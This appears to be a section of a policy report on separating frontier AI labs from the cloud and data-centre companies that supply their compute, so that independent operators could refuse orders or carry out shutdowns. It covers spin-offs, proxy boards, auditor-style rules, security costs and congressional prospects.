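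Companies often spin off a business by distributing its shares to their own shareholders. This needs no buyer, and du Pont shed most of its General Motors shares this way in the 1960s. For Google it would solve very little, because Larry Page and Sergey Brin would end up with a majority of votes in both companies. The specimen rule therefore applies to people as well as companies, so the founders would have to give up control of one. The rule would still let an index fund hold a few percent of each.

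Microsoft would have to give up more than its shares in OpenAI, because its licence may let it run OpenAI's models without asking OpenAI. Under the rule, Microsoft could host the models for OpenAI and buy access to them like any other customer, but its executives could not control their own copies.

If Amazon sold its Anthropic shares to an unconnected buyer, those shares would generally gain votes. If Google's shares also gained votes when sold, the two sales would give votes to more than a quarter of Anthropic's shares, and the co-founders would probably lose their 50.1 percent majority. The Long-Term Benefit Trust would still choose most of the directors.

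The limit on revenue could force SpaceX to take back machines it rents to Anthropic, whose payments could reach about half of SpaceX's revenue. Even if SpaceX found other tenants for those machines, Anthropic could rent only about $3.8 billion worth a quarter, instead of $9.3 billion. Other tenants might be hard to find. A company that rented compute only to frontier labs would need at least five labs as customers, and there are hardly more than five. The limit would therefore favour Amazon and Microsoft, which have many other sources of revenue, over specialists such as CoreWeave. A higher limit for companies that own no lab might be a reasonable compromise.

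### Developers that build their own data centres

A developer that runs its own chips in its own data center has no supplier that could refuse to serve it. Ramzanali's bill would not apply to such a developer, and a strict rule for cloud companies would give developers more reason to build their own data centers.

OpenAI and Anthropic are already moving in this direction. Anthropic announced in November 2025 that it would invest $50 billion in data centres in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, and it has leased the site in Kentucky. OpenAI plans to use an 8-gigawatt campus in Ohio. Other companies will own or finance parts of these sites, but a landlord or lender is a poor substitute for a cloud company if the developer's own staff run the machines.

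The Kentucky site alone would be far above the specimen threshold. An H100 needs roughly 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, so the site's 401 megawatts could power about 267,000 of them. Those chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. The Ohio campus could power more than 5 million H100s, which would provide about three times the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so both sites' real capacity would be higher.

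A flat ban on developers owning data centres would be simple, but it would push OpenAI and Anthropic back towards the cloud companies they are trying to rely on less, and discourage them from paying for new capacity. A better rule would let a developer own the buildings and chips but require an independent operator to run them. The operator's staff would control the power, network connections and administrator accounts, and the developer's engineers would log in as customers. European law allows a similar arrangement for electricity grids.

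An operator with only one customer would normally be a very weak check, because refusing that customer could put it out of business. The regulator could prevent this by collecting a fixed fee from the developer and passing it on to the operator whether or not the machines were running. Only the regulator could replace the operator. The operator would then lose nothing by refusing, unlike any cloud company today.

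The arrangement would have weaknesses. The developer would own the site and might employ the guards, so in a crisis it could try to lock the operator out. The operator would need a way to disconnect the site remotely, which attackers could also try to use. A developer could split its chips among many small sites to stay below the threshold, so the threshold has to apply to their combined total.

### Firewalls and auditor rules

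Instead of breaking up Google, a government could require functional separation, or an internal firewall, between its lab and its data centres, which would have their own managers. Google could also pay these managers according to how well the data centres ran, and not in Alphabet shares, so that they would lose less money by refusing an order. This would be cheap and quick to introduce. But Sundar Pichai could still overrule or replace the managers. A firewall that kept the lab's secrets from the data centre staff could also hide the facts they needed to judge an order.

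Non-voting stakes, like those in Anthropic, leave a supplier with just as much to lose from a refusal.

The rules for auditors are a more useful model, because an auditor is also a paid supplier who must sometimes refuse a client. In the United States, an audit firm may not invest directly in a company it audits or sell it certain other services, such as bookkeeping. The partner in charge of the audit must step aside after five years. Under an international ethics code, a firm must give up a listed client that provides more than 15 percent of its fees for five years in a row.

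Similar rules for AI would stop Amazon from owning shares in Anthropic and might end their joint work on chips. Amazon would also have to move the managers who deal with Anthropic to other jobs every few years. The two companies could still keep their supply contract.

Auditors' history also shows the limits of this approach. Arthur Andersen earned $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000, well under 1 percent of its worldwide revenue, and still approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. Enron mattered much more to Andersen's office in Houston. A limit on one customer's share of a whole company's revenue can therefore miss the dependence of the people who actually make the decision. (Most of the American rules on other services and rotation came after this scandal, so Andersen's failure is not a test of them.)

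### Proxy boards

The US government has a related problem when a foreign company buys an American defence contractor. The company expects the profits, but the government does not want the buyer to learn military secrets or influence secret work. One solution is a proxy agreement, in which the foreign owner gives its votes to at least three American citizens who have security clearances and no earlier ties to either company. The Defense Department must approve them.

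These proxy holders join the contractor's board and run the business largely as if they owned it. The foreign owner keeps the profits but usually has a say only in a few basic decisions, such as selling or merging the business, mortgaging its assets or filing for bankruptcy. The owner can remove a proxy holder only on limited grounds and with the government's agreement. The owner's staff need approval for most visits to the contractor, and the Defense Department reviews the arrangement every year.

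A milder form, the special security agreement, lets the owner keep some directors but requires independent directors to outnumber them. The British company BAE Systems runs its American business under such an agreement.

A proxy board could control Google's data centres while Alphabet still owned them. If the board refused to provide compute, Alphabet would still lose billions, but the board's members would not report to Pichai and would receive a fixed fee, like the engineer on a fixed salary in Tirole's factory.

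The data centres would be less insulated from Alphabet than a defence contractor is from its parent, because a contractor can do most of its work without the parent. Google's data centres run Gemini and search continuously, and their engineers help design the chips, so the proxy holders would constantly have to approve contacts between the two sides. Alphabet would also control new investment in the data centres and could cut it to punish a difficult board.

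Proxy holders normally have to protect the owner's legitimate financial interests as well as national security. A law would have to put the duty to refuse first, or Alphabet could argue that an expensive refusal broke the agreement. The government would also need a penalty. It can take away a defence contractor's clearance, and with it much of the contractor's business, but a cloud unit that sells mainly to private customers could operate without one. Losing the operating licence that Heim and colleagues propose could be the penalty instead.

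| Arrangement | Who would decide on a refusal | What the decider would lose by refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Firewall | A manager the parent can replace | Possibly the job |
| Non-voting stake | The supplier's chief executive | The contract, and value on the shares |
| Auditor-style rules | The supplier's chief executive | The contract |
| Proxy board | Outsiders approved by the government | Very little |
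| Specimen rule | The chief executive of a separate company | At most a fifth of revenue, and value on a 1 percent stake |

A proxy board might be more willing to refuse than a separate company, which would lose a customer by refusing. The board's main weakness is that it relies on the government to choose good people and protect them. That is acceptable when the danger is a reckless developer, but much less so when government officials are giving the improper order.

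### Costs, security and rivalry with China

Separation would slow some technical work, because Google's chip designers and model builders would have to coordinate their plans through contracts. OpenAI and Anthropic reached the frontier on rented machines, but that doesn't show that breaking up an existing company would be easy.

The loss of investment is more serious for young labs. Few other investors would have taken the risks that Amazon and Google took on Anthropic in 2023. The rule could let suppliers invest until a developer passed the 10²⁶ threshold, and then give them three years to sell their stakes. Most successful labs could find other investors by then, especially if they were ready to go public.

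Ramzanali argues that a forced sale need not hurt shareholders, because the company exchanges one asset for another and some corporate groups are worth more when split up. The argument is convincing for shares in Anthropic, which have a market price, although a hurried sale would lower it. It is less convincing for Google DeepMind, whose value depends heavily on Google's chips and products.

Narechania and Sitaraman also argue that separation helps innovation, because investors may avoid a start-up if a cloud company can copy its product or favour a rival one. They point to the growth of internet services after regulators restrained the companies that owned the networks. The argument is strongest for small application makers and weaker for frontier labs, which have attracted huge investments even though their suppliers have competing models.

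Security is a better reason for caution. An independent Google DeepMind would have to trust another company with its model weights. During an attack, the two companies' security teams would have to agree on which machines to disconnect, and a delay of a few hours could give a thief enough time to copy the weights. The rule could let the teams share information about threats and agree on emergency procedures in advance, but some risk would remain. Ramzanali notes that Russian hackers exploited weaknesses in Microsoft's Azure during the SolarWinds attack, which spread to several US government departments. Even a large supplier can have weak security, and its mistakes can expose its customers.

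A refusal could also interrupt useful defensive work, such as a model fixing software flaws. Suppliers should therefore pause training first and leave existing services running, unless a service is itself the danger. They can do this only if developers run training and services on separate machines.

Critics would also say that separation helps China, where ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent run data centres and also build models. An American rule would not bind them, and breaking up Google could distract one of America's leading labs for years. Heim and colleagues accept that rules in one country may push risky projects into places with less oversight. They suggest that the United States and its allies could give other countries access to advanced chips only if they adopt similar rules. This could bring in allies, but China would have little reason to agree to it.

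Narechania and Sitaraman reply that concentration is also a danger to national security, because one failure or attack can disable many services at once. That is true of clouds in general, but selling a lab would not shrink the cloud business that supplied it. The China objection is about speed, so a long transition would answer much of it. A government could require independent operators or proxy boards within a year and allow five years for the sales, since the Ramzanali bill's 12 months looks too short for a company like Google.

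### New powers for suppliers and governments

Separation would make suppliers more independent, and some might misuse that independence. Narechania and Sitaraman point out that a separated platform can still choose its customers and charge some of them prohibitive prices. A cloud company might also threaten to pause a lab's work during a billing dispute. The specimen rule therefore combines a duty to refuse with a duty to treat developers alike, and gives developers a quick appeal. A supplier that acted in bad faith would have to pay damages.

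The government would gain power too, since it would issue the licences and appoint the tribunal. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how officials could use such powers to punish a company that had refused their demands. The law could give the tribunal's members fixed terms, keep ministers from directing individual refusals, and forbid refusals based on a developer's political views or its limits on government use. A court could then strike down an order like Hegseth's, though perhaps only after months of damage.

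Governments can also be too weak to enforce such a rule. At the FTC summit, Sitaraman said that officials might hesitate to act against companies on which the government depends for computing, as some did with the largest banks after the financial crisis. Selling the labs would not remove this dependence, and agencies would have to spread their work over more suppliers to do so.

### Whether Congress could pass it

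Congress probably has the legal power to order such a separation. In 1946 the Supreme Court upheld a law that made electricity and gas holding companies sell many of their businesses. In 2025 it relied on national security to uphold a law that banned TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner sold it. Google or Anthropic could still argue that the rule restricts speech or takes property without fair payment, and the outcome might depend on how much time they were given to sell.

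The politics are harder. Jayapal introduced an earlier separation bill, the Ending Platform Monopolies Act, in 2021. It had support from both parties and a House committee approved it, but Congress never passed it. Even milder rules face strong resistance. Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026) reported in June that industry opposed a competition bill from Republican Charles Grassley and Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

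Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, so Jayapal's framework has a better chance of getting a hearing. A bill would still need President Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. The companies affected include some of the country's largest employers and investors, and Amazon's headquarters is in Jayapal's district.

Narechania and Sitaraman warn that waiting makes regulation harder, because an industry gains political power as it grows. As a smaller first step, Congress could add an independence rule to one of the shutdown bills. The rule would require that a person or company outside the developer be able to carry out a shutdown order, and would forbid them to own shares in the developer. This would leave Google and SpaceX intact, but it would put an independent operator inside their data centres before the next generation of sites opened.
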